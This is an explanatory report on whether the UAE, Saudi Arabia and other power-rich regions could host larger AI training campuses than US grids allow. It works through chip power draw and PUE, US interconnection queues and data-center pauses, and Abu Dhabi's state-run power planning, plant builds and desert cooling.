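# Gulf states and other power-rich regions as sites for the largest AI training campuses

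## Why electricity limits the size of a training run

An AI training campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site that share power and network connections, where a company can train new AI models. Companies now plan the largest campuses at a gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) or more. One gigawatt is about what the city of Seattle uses on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Getting that much power to one site is slow in much of the United States, where some waits for a grid connection now exceed five years, according to *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce. Some governments elsewhere offer it sooner, chiefly those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, but also those of France, the Canadian province of Alberta, and northern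 regions with hydropower.

Many factors besides electricity affect whether one of those places could host a larger single training run than US sites can. We start with electricity because it limits how many chips can run at one site at the same time.

### One computation on many chips

A training run is one continuous computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The chips feed the model a batch of text or other data, measure how far its output is from the correct output, calculate the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and apply those changes. A large run repeats this step with a new batch many thousands of times over weeks or months.

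A single chip cannot hold a frontier model or process the training data in a useful time, so developers split the work. Each chip holds a slice of the model and passes its intermediate results to the chips that hold the neighboring slices. Many copies of the model run side by side, each on its own share of the batch, and all the copies must pool their results before the weights can change. In the usual arrangement, a chip that finishes early waits for the rest. Slow links between chips therefore leave chips idle, which is expensive in a run that uses 100,000 of them.

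Manufacturers pack the chips tightly into cabinet-like racks so that they can exchange data quickly, and cables and switches join the racks into a cluster. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two meters tall, and takes up about half a square meter of floor. In the current GB300 version, the chips pool about 20,000 gigabytes of memory, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. Such a rack draws well over 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW for an ordinary data-center rack. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, which carries it outdoors.

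Distance to the user matters much less. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas needs about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York and four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs something like ten seconds to write a thousand words. A training run has no waiting users at all. As far as speed goes, then, a Californian company can train in Abu Dhabi or northern Norway as well as in Texas, provided the chips there sit close to one another. (Developers can also spread one run over several sites, at the price of harder networking and more points of failure.)

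### Why the unit is the megawatt

Chip counts soon become outdated as a measure of a campus's size. TrendForce puts the GB300 rack at about 150 kW, its successor, the VR200, at about 225 kW, and the Rubin Ultra rack due in the second half of 2027 at about 660 kW. "100,000 chips" therefore refers to a different machine, with different electricity use, every year or two. The grid connection and the cooling plant remain in place when the owner replaces the chips.

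Outsiders can also estimate how much power a campus uses. Cooling equipment stands outdoors because it has to release the building's heat, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the fans in satellite pictures to estimate the cooling capacity, and from that the electricity the computers use and the likely number of chips. Permits for backup generators provide a second estimate. The method is rough, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

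A site's power capacity limits how many chips can run at once. A developer with less power can still increase a run's total computing by training for longer or using chips that do more work per watt.

### From chips to megawatts

A cluster of 100,000 GB300 chips is a realistic order of magnitude for a large training run, though the figure is a round number and not a forecast. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained its model Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip.

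At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks. TrendForce originally forecast that a GB300 rack would draw 135 to 140 kW. Using 140:

1,390 racks × 140 kW ≈ 194 MW

This is the IT load, the power that chips, servers and network equipment draw. The site as a whole needs more, because cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment come on top. Engineers express the difference as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by its IT load. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead whatever. One US national laboratory reports 1.036 for its own computing center in NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Power Usage Effectiveness*, which is about as good as it gets. With a PUE of 1.18, a good value for a large new site:

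194 MW × 1.18 ≈ 230 MW

Over a year at full load, that comes to 2.0 terawatt-hours (TWh). All the UAE's data centers together used about 3 TWh in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that the adviser Andrea Zanon cites in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National.

230 MW is probably too low, for three reasons. First, the figure for power per rack has risen. Second, TrendForce's newer figure of 150 kW better matches the power draw of the rack's components. SemiAnalysis gives 1,400 watts per GB300 chip, so 72 chips alone draw 101 kW. Epoch AI finds that in the previous generation, the GB200, the other components inside the servers added 53% to the chips' draw, and the same ratio here would give 154 kW. Third, some of the IT load is outside these racks, in the switches that connect them and in management computers, and Epoch AI adds 14% for this.

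A PUE of 1.18 is optimistic for a desert. AWS's *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) reports a measured average of 1.25 across the UAE data centers of Amazon's cloud division in 2025, down from 1.36 two years earlier. Khazna, the Emirati company that builds the Abu Dhabi campus, designs its new Gulf facilities for 1.5 or below, according to *Khazna publishes first ESG Report, establishes baseline for transparent sustainability reporting* (2026) from the state news agency WAM. Because 1.5 is a design limit, Amazon's measured average is the better guide to what a well-run site in that climate achieves. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports a worldwide average of 1.52, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size, with new large sites often at 1.3 or lower.

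These figures are mostly yearly averages, which work for calculating energy use over a year. But the grid connection has to supply enough power for the hottest afternoon, when cooling uses the most electricity. Epoch AI therefore uses a peak PUE, the site's maximum power divided by its maximum IT load, and assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

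| Assumptions for 100,000 GB300 chips | IT load | Site power | Chips per GW of site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 kW per rack, PUE 1.18 | 194 MW | 230 MW | 436,000 |
| 150 kW per rack, PUE 1.25 | 208 MW | 260 MW | 384,000 |
| 150 kW per rack, 14% for other IT equipment, PUE 1.4 | 238 MW | 333 MW | 301,000 |
| The same with PUE 1.5 | 238 MW | 356 MW | 281,000 |

So a gigawatt of site power runs about 280,000 to 440,000 chips of this generation. In VR200 racks, which also hold 72 chips each, 100,000 chips would need about 313 MW for the racks alone.

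A campus's size in gigawatts is ambiguous unless the figure is labelled as IT load or site power. Some deals specify which. In Ohio, OpenAI is leasing 8 GW of IT load at a campus that SB Energy will build, own and operate, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in August 2026. At a PUE of 1.25, that campus would need 10 GW from its power plants and the grid. Many announcements don't specify, and a reader who guesses wrong will be off by a fifth or more, on top of any other uncertainty.

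### From an announcement to a run

Announced capacity is the power developers say a project will reach, whether or not anyone has built or contracted any of it. That capacity must pass through seven stages before it can power a training run, and some can be lost at each stage.

1. Land: the developer controls a site with room for the buildings, the substation and perhaps a power plant.
2. Power contract: a utility or plant owner commits to deliver a certain load by a certain date.
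3. Building: halls, cooling and electrical equipment go up, usually in phases over several years.
4. Energized capacity: the halls have power and are ready to run chips.
5. Installed chips: someone has bought the racks, received them, and made them work as a cluster.
6. One tenant's share: the part of those chips that a single AI developer owns or rents.
7. One run's share: the part of its chips that this developer gives to one training run.

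Projects in the United States also shrink and stall. According to Epoch AI, the developer of the Goodnight campus in Texas cut its construction plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT load at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. An owner with a finished, energized hall (stage 4) may therefore still have to spend two thirds of the total on equipment, including chips that another government might not let it buy.

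Satellite images can show land being cleared, roofs going up and cooling units being installed, but they are of little use for the last two stages. Epoch AI says it often does not know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies tend to be secret. A single site also may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, and those buildings may not share a network fast enough for training.

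A campus's chips may be used for training, which makes a model, or for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Inference does not require the whole campus to work together, because a small group of chips handles each request and the next request can go to another building or continent. It can therefore use scattered halls that would be useless for one very large training run. The same chips can do either job, and developers also need many of them for experiments, so an observer outside a campus can tell almost nothing about how its chips are divided among these uses.

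A campus's stated purpose gives some indication of how its power will be used. When the UAE and its American partners announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, The National's *UAE's Stargate data centre deal is a sign of things to come* (2025) described it as a home for US cloud companies and large enterprises, which would use it for regional computing and serve many countries. This suggests several tenants and a lot of inference. A large training run is still possible, but the description gives no reason to expect that all 5 GW would go to training one model.

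An invented example shows how little of a campus's power may go to its largest training run. Suppose a finished campus, full of chips, draws 5 GW of site power. With a PUE of 1.25, the IT load is 4 GW, which four tenants share equally. One tenant uses 600 MW of its 1 GW to serve users, 100 MW for experiments and the remaining 300 MW for its largest run. Counting only rack power, that run has about 144,000 GB300 chips and uses 7.5% of the campus's power. A rival that devoted its own 1 GW campus in Texas to one run would have 800 MW of IT load at the same PUE, more than two and a half times as much. A government that wanted a record could insist on a single tenant. But the comparison that matters is between the largest runs, and campus size decides it only if one developer gets most of the site.

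### What has to hold at one site

A single training run needs a single site, so a country with a far smaller grid than the United States might still host one enormous campus, even if it could never match American computing in total. It would have to bring enough power to that one site. Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027, which would be around half of France's power generation and 90% of Britain's. The largest planned campus Epoch AI then knew of, Fairwater at 3.3 GW, would take about 5% of French generation and 9% of British.

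For a record training run to happen in the Gulf or another power-rich region, six conditions must hold at one site at the same time. First, the host must deliver firm power, meaning power at any hour, including the hour of highest national demand. It must do so sooner or in larger amounts than US sites get it, and the amount needed for a record rises as those sites grow. Second, the buildings must go up roughly on schedule. Third, chips must arrive in the hundreds of thousands, in competition with American buyers. Fourth, Washington must permit the sale, because US export rules cover the best chips. Fifth, the site must be safe from attack. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, according to The National. Sixth, a developer capable of frontier training must choose to do it there, with the weights of its most valuable model sitting in a foreign country. A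 surplus of one condition, such as cheap electricity, does not make up for the lack of another, such as an export license.

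## What a foreign site has to beat: how fast US campuses get power

The largest AI campus in the United States is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists its IT load, the power available for computing equipment alone, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Two months earlier, the largest was xAI's Colossus 2 campus in Memphis, at 946 MW. The table shows how much capacity each leading campus has energized and how much it should have by 2028.

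| Campus | Energized IT load, November 2026 | Planned IT load | Planned completion | Planned site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW | spring 2028 | 2.7 GW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 2.3 GW |
| Stargate New Mexico (for OpenAI) | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 2.5 GW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 2.0 GW |
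| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 2.1 GW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW | | |

Epoch AI names the three largest campuses by energized capacity and the five largest by planned capacity. A campus missing from one of these lists must be smaller than the smallest campus on it, so the table gives its capacity as "under" that figure. The last column is planned IT load multiplied by Epoch AI's default peak PUE, counting Meta as a big cloud company.

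These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 in most cases, so Colossus 2 may well be ahead of New Carlisle. The Abilene figure includes two buildings that Oracle hasn't confirmed. Oracle told investors in September that it had six of the eight, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, as Kern reported in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026).

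The planned figures cover only campuses where construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, which probably explains why the 8 GW campus in Ohio isn't at the top of the list. Plans also change for sites under construction. In late 2025 the estimate for Fairwater was 3.3 GW, compared with 2.7 GW of site power in the table.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued until spring 2028, the record would rise about sixfold, while the planned power of the largest campus would only a little more than double. The trend will slow unless newer chips do almost three times as much work per watt. A foreign campus with enough power but last year's chips could fall behind quickly.

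The largest of these sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A grid connection that takes longer than that delays the whole project.

### Getting a grid connection

Two grids matter most for US data centers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas, and PJM Interconnection runs the grid for much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, including most of Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio. Those four states are among the five largest markets for planned data centers, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

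Interconnection begins when a developer requests a number of megawatts at a particular place. Requests far exceed what anyone will build. In August 2026 ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, more than five times Texas's record demand, and about 90% of them came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). A developer can request power for the same campus in several places and build wherever the connection comes first. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the load would never arrive. According to Kern, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state, prove site control, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency.

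The next step is a study in which engineers simulate the grid with the new load and look for lines and transformers that would overload. The result for one campus depends on which nearby projects go ahead, so a withdrawal can force the engineers to redo the studies for the rest. ERCOT therefore planned to study many projects together in a first group called Batch Zero and work out how much power each could have. In September it provisionally put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in the top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, and excluded 373 (302.2 GW), according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The top tier alone comes to more than 70% of the grid's record demand.

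The grid operator PJM currently carries out three full impact studies. In November 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to approve a single 12-month process that would study new loads and new power plants together. PJM's filing describes this as twice as fast as the current process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). That implies the studies now take about two years, though PJM made the comparison to support its own proposal.

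The third step is construction. The utility builds or strengthens lines and substations, and increasingly the customer pays. A draft standard contract in Texas would charge the data center the full cost of its own connection, plus nonrefundable contributions to the wider transmission work, the National Law Review reports. In Virginia, customers who sign from January 2027 on will have to commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. For a gigawatt, that is up to $1.5 billion, which would rule out many speculators but is small next to the roughly $38 billion it costs to build and equip a gigawatt of IT load.

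Finally, the grid operator approves energization, and the campus starts to draw power, often in stages as halls open. Texas stopped this step in August for data centers of 75 MW or more.

Study times are easier to establish than total waits, because many requests never end in a connection, but the available dates give a rough idea of the total. PJM expects to accept the first applications under its faster process in late November 2027. A campus that applied then would finish twelve months of study in late 2028, and any upgrades would be built after that, so it could hardly count on a full grid connection before 2029. TrendForce's figure of more than five years applies to the slowest US connections. In Texas, a finished building that needed approval on August 3 had waited four months by early December, and ERCOT had given no public date for the wait to end.

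PJM needs more power plants as well as new lines. It forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers. It expects a supply shortfall from 2027 and wanted to require large new users either to bring extra power or to be the first to lose supply in an emergency. FERC rejected that requirement in October, saying that states decide which customers to cut off, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

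In June FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators, not including ERCOT, to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. All six have now filed proposals, which differ on costs, on curtailment and on whether a project must bring its own supply, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). In *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026), the economists Makholm and Olive doubt that the orders will work. They argue that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that US utility regulation was never meant for a private industry of this size and risk. They also observe that developers have already started bypassing the queue.

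### Power without the wait

The most direct way around the queue is to build a power plant at the campus. According to Rystad Energy, about half of the capacity planned in Texas will be in data centers that generate some or all of their own power. These are still plans, and on-site plants can be delayed like any other part of a project. But Kern finds that the Texas projects that get built tend to have their own power and a committed customer. His examples are the Abilene campus and a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

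Most on-site plants burn natural gas. In a gas turbine, hot combustion gases spin a shaft that drives a generator. A developer can install many small turbines or a few large ones. To supply 1 GW from 50 MW turbines, a campus with no grid connection would need twenty running at full output, plus spares to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

Fuel is a modest part of the cost. A turbine that is 40% efficient needs 2.5 GW of heat to produce 1 GW of electricity, or about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. At an assumed price of $4 per million British thermal units, that gas costs roughly $300 million a year, about 1% of the cost of building and equipping the campus. The plant itself costs more. At an illustrative $3 billion per gigawatt, it would add about a tenth to the cost of the campus. A developer whose campus would otherwise sit idle for two years has good reason to pay for both.

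Besides money, the plant needs turbines and a gas supply. Only a handful of manufacturers make the large turbines, so a late buyer has to wait for a factory slot. Smaller turbines and engines widen the choice but usually burn more gas per unit of electricity. The site also needs a pipeline with spare capacity, and a new branch line has its own permits and construction time. Makholm and Olive are fairly optimistic about pipelines, describing the interstate system as highly competitive and expecting data centers to use it.

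Texas has just shown that air permits can limit how fast a campus gets power. The August pause covered only connections to ERCOT's grid, so it exempted projects with their own power and places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, as Jacobs explained in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. In September the governor stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centers. After that, even a developer that had ordered turbines and didn't need the grid could be held up for lack of an air permit.

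A campus can also avoid the queue by locating beside an existing power plant or paying for one to return to service. Makholm and Olive cite the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. An existing plant already has heavy transmission lines, and a reactor needs no new gas supply. However, few such plants exist. If a campus takes the output of a plant that was already running, less is left for everyone else on the grid, which is why FERC's June orders covered the rules for these arrangements, among other subjects.

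Batteries solve a different problem, since they store electricity but don't produce it. Running a 1 GW campus for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, which then has to be recharged. Batteries are useful because a grid is short of power for relatively few hours a year. A campus that can run on batteries or reduce its consumption in those hours may get connected before the utility has finished every upgrade. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, the engineer Savalia (2026) expects such flexible customers to get power sooner. PJM's November filing includes a non-firm service for them, which PJM can interrupt.

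Rare power interruptions are tolerable for a training run. The developer saves the state of the model, stops the chips and resumes later. Losing power for fifty hours in a year would reduce the running time by 0.6%. Frequent or unannounced cuts would do more damage, because the chips work in step and the run has to restart from its last saved state.

### The pauses in Texas and elsewhere

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted the state to data-center companies, ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving large data centers to start drawing power from the grid. The audit covers financing, electricity and water use, on-site power plants and ownership. Only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier state survey on water and power, according to Jacobs. With a connection at stake, 95%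 of the projects responded to the audit, KEDT reported in *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

Texas's environmental agency resumed issuing permits on November 16, and one of the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase. News reports that month said the state had lifted its freeze, but the National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them on December 17.

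A further pause may follow in January. On November 3 Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to stop all data-center approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. She takes office on January 19, and the legislative session ends on May 31.

In July, New York's governor made it the first state to halt new data centers above 50 MW while state officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). By early December, a stricter bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). Most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

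The November elections added several governors to the opponents. In Wisconsin, home of the largest planned campus, David Crowley wants a pause during an environmental review. Amy Acton in Ohio would make data centers pay all their energy costs and supply their own power, according to Infobae's *Cuatro gobernadores electos de Estados Unidos quieren frenar los centros de datos* (2026). An on-site gas plant might therefore help get a project approved in Ohio, but it might not exempt a project in Texas from the next pause. In Georgia, governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has promised to halt construction by executive order, but it is unclear whether courts would uphold the order, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026).

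Nine states with 41% of the country's planned data-center capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). That figure overstates the likely effect on the campuses in the table, because most of the pledges concern projects that haven't started construction. Rystad Energy estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. Another year of pauses would delay more than 10 GW, leaving the country with about 170 GW installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Slow construction causes more delay, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. The analysts made these forecasts before any of the new governors had taken office.

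Construction figures support the view that the effect so far is limited. Developers started building 8.4 GW of data-center capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the record spring quarter, but October was the second-biggest month for starts that Cleanview has recorded. The October starts included 720 MW in West Virginia for Anthropic and 450 MW at Abilene for Microsoft. Across the United States, 58 GW is under construction, almost as much as the 65 GW already operating. These totals cover data centers of every kind.

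Developers are nevertheless changing their terms. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to avoid nondisclosure agreements in data-center deals, keep the cost of its electricity off residents' bills and use less power at peak times. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said some projects might be delayed (Bass, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, 2026). A grid operator would also want lower peak use in exchange for connecting a campus earlier.

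### What "larger than US grids allow" means

The strain on US grids comes mostly from the combined demand of many projects. Texas can't connect 474 GW, but one well-funded developer may still be able to get 2 GW at one site. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have about a gigawatt each, and five campuses already under construction have plans for 1.5 to 2.3 GW of IT load. A campus that also builds its own power plant can grow beyond what the local grid could deliver. Its size then depends on turbines, gas, permits and money, none of which obviously limits it to 2 or 3 GW.

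A foreign site therefore has to beat the largest campus that an American developer can power by any means. If Fairwater finishes on time, a foreign site that opens in mid-2028 has to beat about 2.3 GW of IT load, which is 2.8 GW of site power at a PUE of 1.25. If Fairwater slips and New Carlisle doesn't, it has to beat 1.9 GW. A foreign campus that reached 1 GW of IT load in 2028 would only match what Indiana has today.

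Where a foreign site has an advantage, it is speed. A host with spare power plants and transmission lines could supply a gigawatt while an American developer was still waiting for a grid study or an air permit. A host that has to build new gas plants for the campus buys turbines from the same manufacturers as developers in Texas, so it can save time only on permits and pipelines, or by putting the campus ahead of other electricity customers.

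## How Gulf governments supply power to a campus

The state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) is the single buyer of electricity for Abu Dhabi's grid and plans which power plants the grid needs. The government that wants the campus therefore also controls the demand forecast, the main builders of power plants and the transmission lines, and a developer doesn't have to compete with hundreds of other projects for a grid connection. This saves a lot of time when the grid has power to spare, but otherwise EWEC has to order new plants, and a large gas plant takes years to build.

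### From a forecast to a power line

The planning process described in EWEC (2023) starts with a forecast of electricity demand for every hour of the next 20 years. If the government approves a campus that will draw 1 GW, the forecast rises by a gigawatt in each of those hours. Planners then calculate which plants the grid will need. EWEC orders the plants, buys their fuel and decides hour by hour which ones run.

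EWEC usually orders a plant through a tender. The winning bidder signs a power purchase agreement, a contract in which EWEC promises to buy the plant's electricity for decades. Banks lend most of the money because they can rely on that promise. The state normally keeps a majority stake and foreign companies take the rest, which reduces the risk for lenders and keeps prices low, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026). Two state-backed companies, the Abu Dhabi utility TAQA and the renewable energy developer Masdar, do much of the building. A TAQA subsidiary builds the transmission lines and substations.

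This arrangement avoids several causes of delay in the United States. The government picks the site, so developers don't request power for the same campus in five places. Planners don't have to redo their studies whenever a speculative project drops out, and no federal regulator overrules the grid operator on who must provide new power plants. The adviser Andrea Zanon argues in The National that competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than the cheap energy.

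However, a campus has few alternatives if EWEC can't supply it. Gulf states generally don't let a company buy electricity directly from an independent power plant, according to Chambers, and most prohibit delivering it to a particular customer over the public grid. In Abu Dhabi, a company can get a license to generate its own power on site.

Tenders can also be slow. In its plan for 2024 to 2037, EWEC asked for 2.5 GW of combined-cycle gas capacity by 2028, according to Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions-free water production by 2031*. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of its gas turbines to make steam for another turbine, so it burns less gas than an open-cycle plant, which has no steam stage, but is harder to build. The energy newsletter MEES reported in April 2025 that the tender for the combined-cycle plant, Taweelah C, was already under way. MEED's *UAE power sector hits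 record $8.9bn in contracts* forecast an award by the end of that year, but it came in June 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa-led consortium awarded Taweelah C power project contract by UAE's EWEC* (2026). The owners secured their loans in November and expect to start operating in 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026). The process would then take about four years from tender to power, hardly faster than a slow US grid connection.

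### The plants meant for data centers

EWEC can move faster with a simpler plant and a state-owned builder. In April 2025 it signed a contract with TAQA for a 1 GW open-cycle gas plant at Al Dhafra. TAQA owns the whole plant. MEES reports that the two companies completed financing for the $980 million project that December and that the plant is due online in 2027. According to their joint announcement, published by Zawya as *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*, the plant's customers are data centers and about 85% of the cost is borrowed.

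Masdar is building a plant that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. According to Masdar (2026), construction began in October 2025 and the plant should operate in 2027. Thirteen banks are lending $5.1 billion of the $6.1 billion cost.

| Plant | Type | Capacity | Cost | Status | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah | nuclear | 5.6 GW | | running | |
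| Al Dhafra | open-cycle gas | 1 GW | $0.98 billion | under construction | 2027 |
| Masdar's round-the-clock plant | solar and batteries | 1 GW continuous | $6.1 billion | under construction | 2027 |
| Taweelah C | combined-cycle gas | 2.6 GW | $2.1 billion | loans secured, early site work | 2029 |
| Al Nouf 1 | combined-cycle gas | 3.3 GW | | four bids received | third quarter of 2029 |

The figures for Al Nouf 1 come from Zawya's *EWEC receives four proposals for the development of Al Nouf 1*. Taweelah C and Al Nouf 1 serve the grid in general, unlike the two plants due in 2027, although EWEC cites data centers as one reason for building Taweelah C.

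The two plants due in 2027 may provide less than 2 GW of firm power. According to the joint announcement, Al Dhafra will support the solar plant. If the gas turbines have to be held in reserve for dusty days, the two plants together can guarantee between 1 and 2 GW.

The Barakah nuclear plant runs day and night, which suits a data center well. But its electricity already goes to other customers. If a campus took some of it, gas plants elsewhere would have to burn more gas to replace it.

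The single buyer does not control the factories that make the equipment. Siemens Energy builds the turbines for Taweelah C in Germany and the generators in Charlotte, North Carolina, according to Zawya's *Siemens Energy to supply turbines, technology to 2.6GW Taweelah C power project* (2026). American developers order from the same company. Large transformers also come from few manufacturers, and a buyer may wait two years or more for one.

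A state utility can at least order turbines before any tenant has signed, a risk few private developers could take. MEED's *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant* (2026) reports that Etihad Water and Electricity, another UAE utility, reserved turbines for the plant in September. TAQA may also have paid extra for speed at Al Dhafra. That open-cycle plant costs about a fifth more per gigawatt than Taweelah C, even though open-cycle plants are normally cheaper.

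Batteries are probably easier to get. The Chinese manufacturer Sungrow agreed in May to supply 7.5 GWh for Masdar's plant, according to AAP's *Sungrow and Masdar Sign 7.5GWh Energy Storage System* (2026). US tariffs make the same batteries more expensive for a campus in Texas.

### The campus in the national energy balance

If the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus is IT load, and the PUE is 1.18, the campus at full load would use:

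5 GW × 1.18 × 8,760 hours ≈ 51.7 TWh a year

The Wood Mackenzie analysts Groues and McCarthy projected in *Digital load, clean grid* that national demand would be about 173 TWh in 2025, so the campus would add 30%, or 25% if the 5 GW is site power. A 30% increase would be about as much electricity as all the UAE's nuclear and renewable plants produced in 2024, when they supplied 29.7% of the 177 TWh generated, according to MEES.

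Existing plants could produce a good part of this energy, because many of them are little used outside the summer. TRENDS MENA's *Green energy meets 80 percent of Abu Dhabi demand* reports that EWEC's system at one point needed only 7.7 GW, of which clean power supplied about 6.2 GW. On a hot August day, demand is around two and a half times as high. A campus would need new plants mainly to keep running through the summer, since no developer would leave chips worth tens of billions of dollars idle for that long.

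Wood Mackenzie's forecast of data-center demand is far below what the campus would need. It expects all the UAE's data centers to use a little over 6 TWh in 2030, about 3 TWh more than in 2025, which is equivalent to a continuous load of about 340 MW. The first gigawatt of the campus would use 8.8 TWh a year at full load, even if that gigawatt covers the whole site, including cooling. So either the forecast is much too low or most of that first gigawatt will still be empty or lightly used in 2030.

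EWEC's announcement of its 2024–2037 plan gives no separate figure for data centers. Its earlier forecast, from 2023, had peak load rising from 16.39 GW in 2022 to 21.6 GW in 2029, MEES reported. The full campus would need 5.9 GW, more than the 5.2 GW of growth forecast for the whole system. EWEC made both the plan and the forecast before the UAE announced the campus in May 2025. That month, the energy minister said demand from data centers was "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

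EWEC has since raised its forecast for Abu Dhabi's solar capacity in 2030 from about 7.5 GW in its 2024 plan to 15.5 GW, Khaleej Times reports. Clean-energy targets explain some of the increase, and solar panels need batteries to supply a campus after sunset.

### Cooling in desert heat

The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which is hard to release into hot desert air. Liquid-cooled racks can take in water at around 40°C. On a cool day, outdoor fans can bring the water down to that temperature, but they can't cool it below the temperature of the air, and August afternoons in Abu Dhabi often exceed 40°C. The campus then needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators. If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, removing 1 GW of heat takes 250 MW of electricity.

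Evaporating water uses much less electricity. Removing 1 GW of heat this way takes roughly 36,000 cubic meters of water a day, plus some to flush out salts. Abu Dhabi would have to desalinate it, but modern desalination uses only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, or around 5 MW for this volume. The volume is about 1% of the desalination capacity EWEC plans for 2031. Humid coastal air limits how far evaporation can cool the water, but 40°C is usually achievable.

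Heat makes a Gulf campus somewhat less efficient but not impractical. Amazon measured an average PUE of 1.25 in the UAE, which means using about 6% more power than a site at 1.18 for the same IT load. The difference is larger on the hottest afternoons, when 5 GW of IT load would need 7 GW at Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4.

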